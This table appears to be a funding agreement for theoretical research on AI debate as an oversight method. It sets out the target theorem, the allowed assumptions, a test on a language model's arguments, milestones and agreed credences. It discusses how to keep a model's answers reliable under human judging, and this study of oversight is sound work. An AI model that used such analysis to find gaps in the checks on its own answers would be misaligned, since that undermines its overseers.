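| Item | What the funder and the team agree |
|---|---|
| Target statement | With ρ = 4 and d = 5, the prover is right on more than 90% of questions at every approximate equilibrium, even if its knowledge or the stability of its argument fails on 1% of questions. The team may change how the protocol assigns rewards. |
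| Assumptions allowed | The human judge is right in the final round. The estimator is no larger than in the 2025 theorem. Training ends within 0.000005 of an equilibrium. |
| Easier version ruled out | The team may not assume that the prover recognises the questions on which the conditions fail, since it could then simply decline to bet on them. |
| Required strength | A prover that is always right, with stable arguments, must still expect at least 1/4,096. The theorem must cover a majority vote among ten studies, seven of which support the conclusion (ρ = 3.5). |
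| Assumption to weaken next | The human judge is wrong on an unknown 1% of questions. |
| Link to a real system | A language model argues for its answers to 300 questions, with ten pieces of evidence for each. The team tests all 1,024 combinations of true and false evidence per question and calculates ρ. If ρ is at most 4 for all 300, the team can be about 95% confident that stability fails on fewer than 1% of similar questions. It tests separately whether the model can judge each piece of evidence correctly. |
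| If the team disproves the statement | The milestone is met. The funder stops paying for versions that tolerate a 1% failure rate and looks for ways to detect unstable arguments before a debate. |
| If the proof stalls | After nine months, the team submits its special cases and the step that fails. An outside specialist advises whether to continue, narrow the target or change the question. The funder pays for the full year in any case. |
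| Weight agreed in advance | The funder gives the proof a 50% chance of appearing if the agenda is productive and 20% if it is not. A proof would therefore raise a credence of 20% that the agenda is productive to about 38%. |
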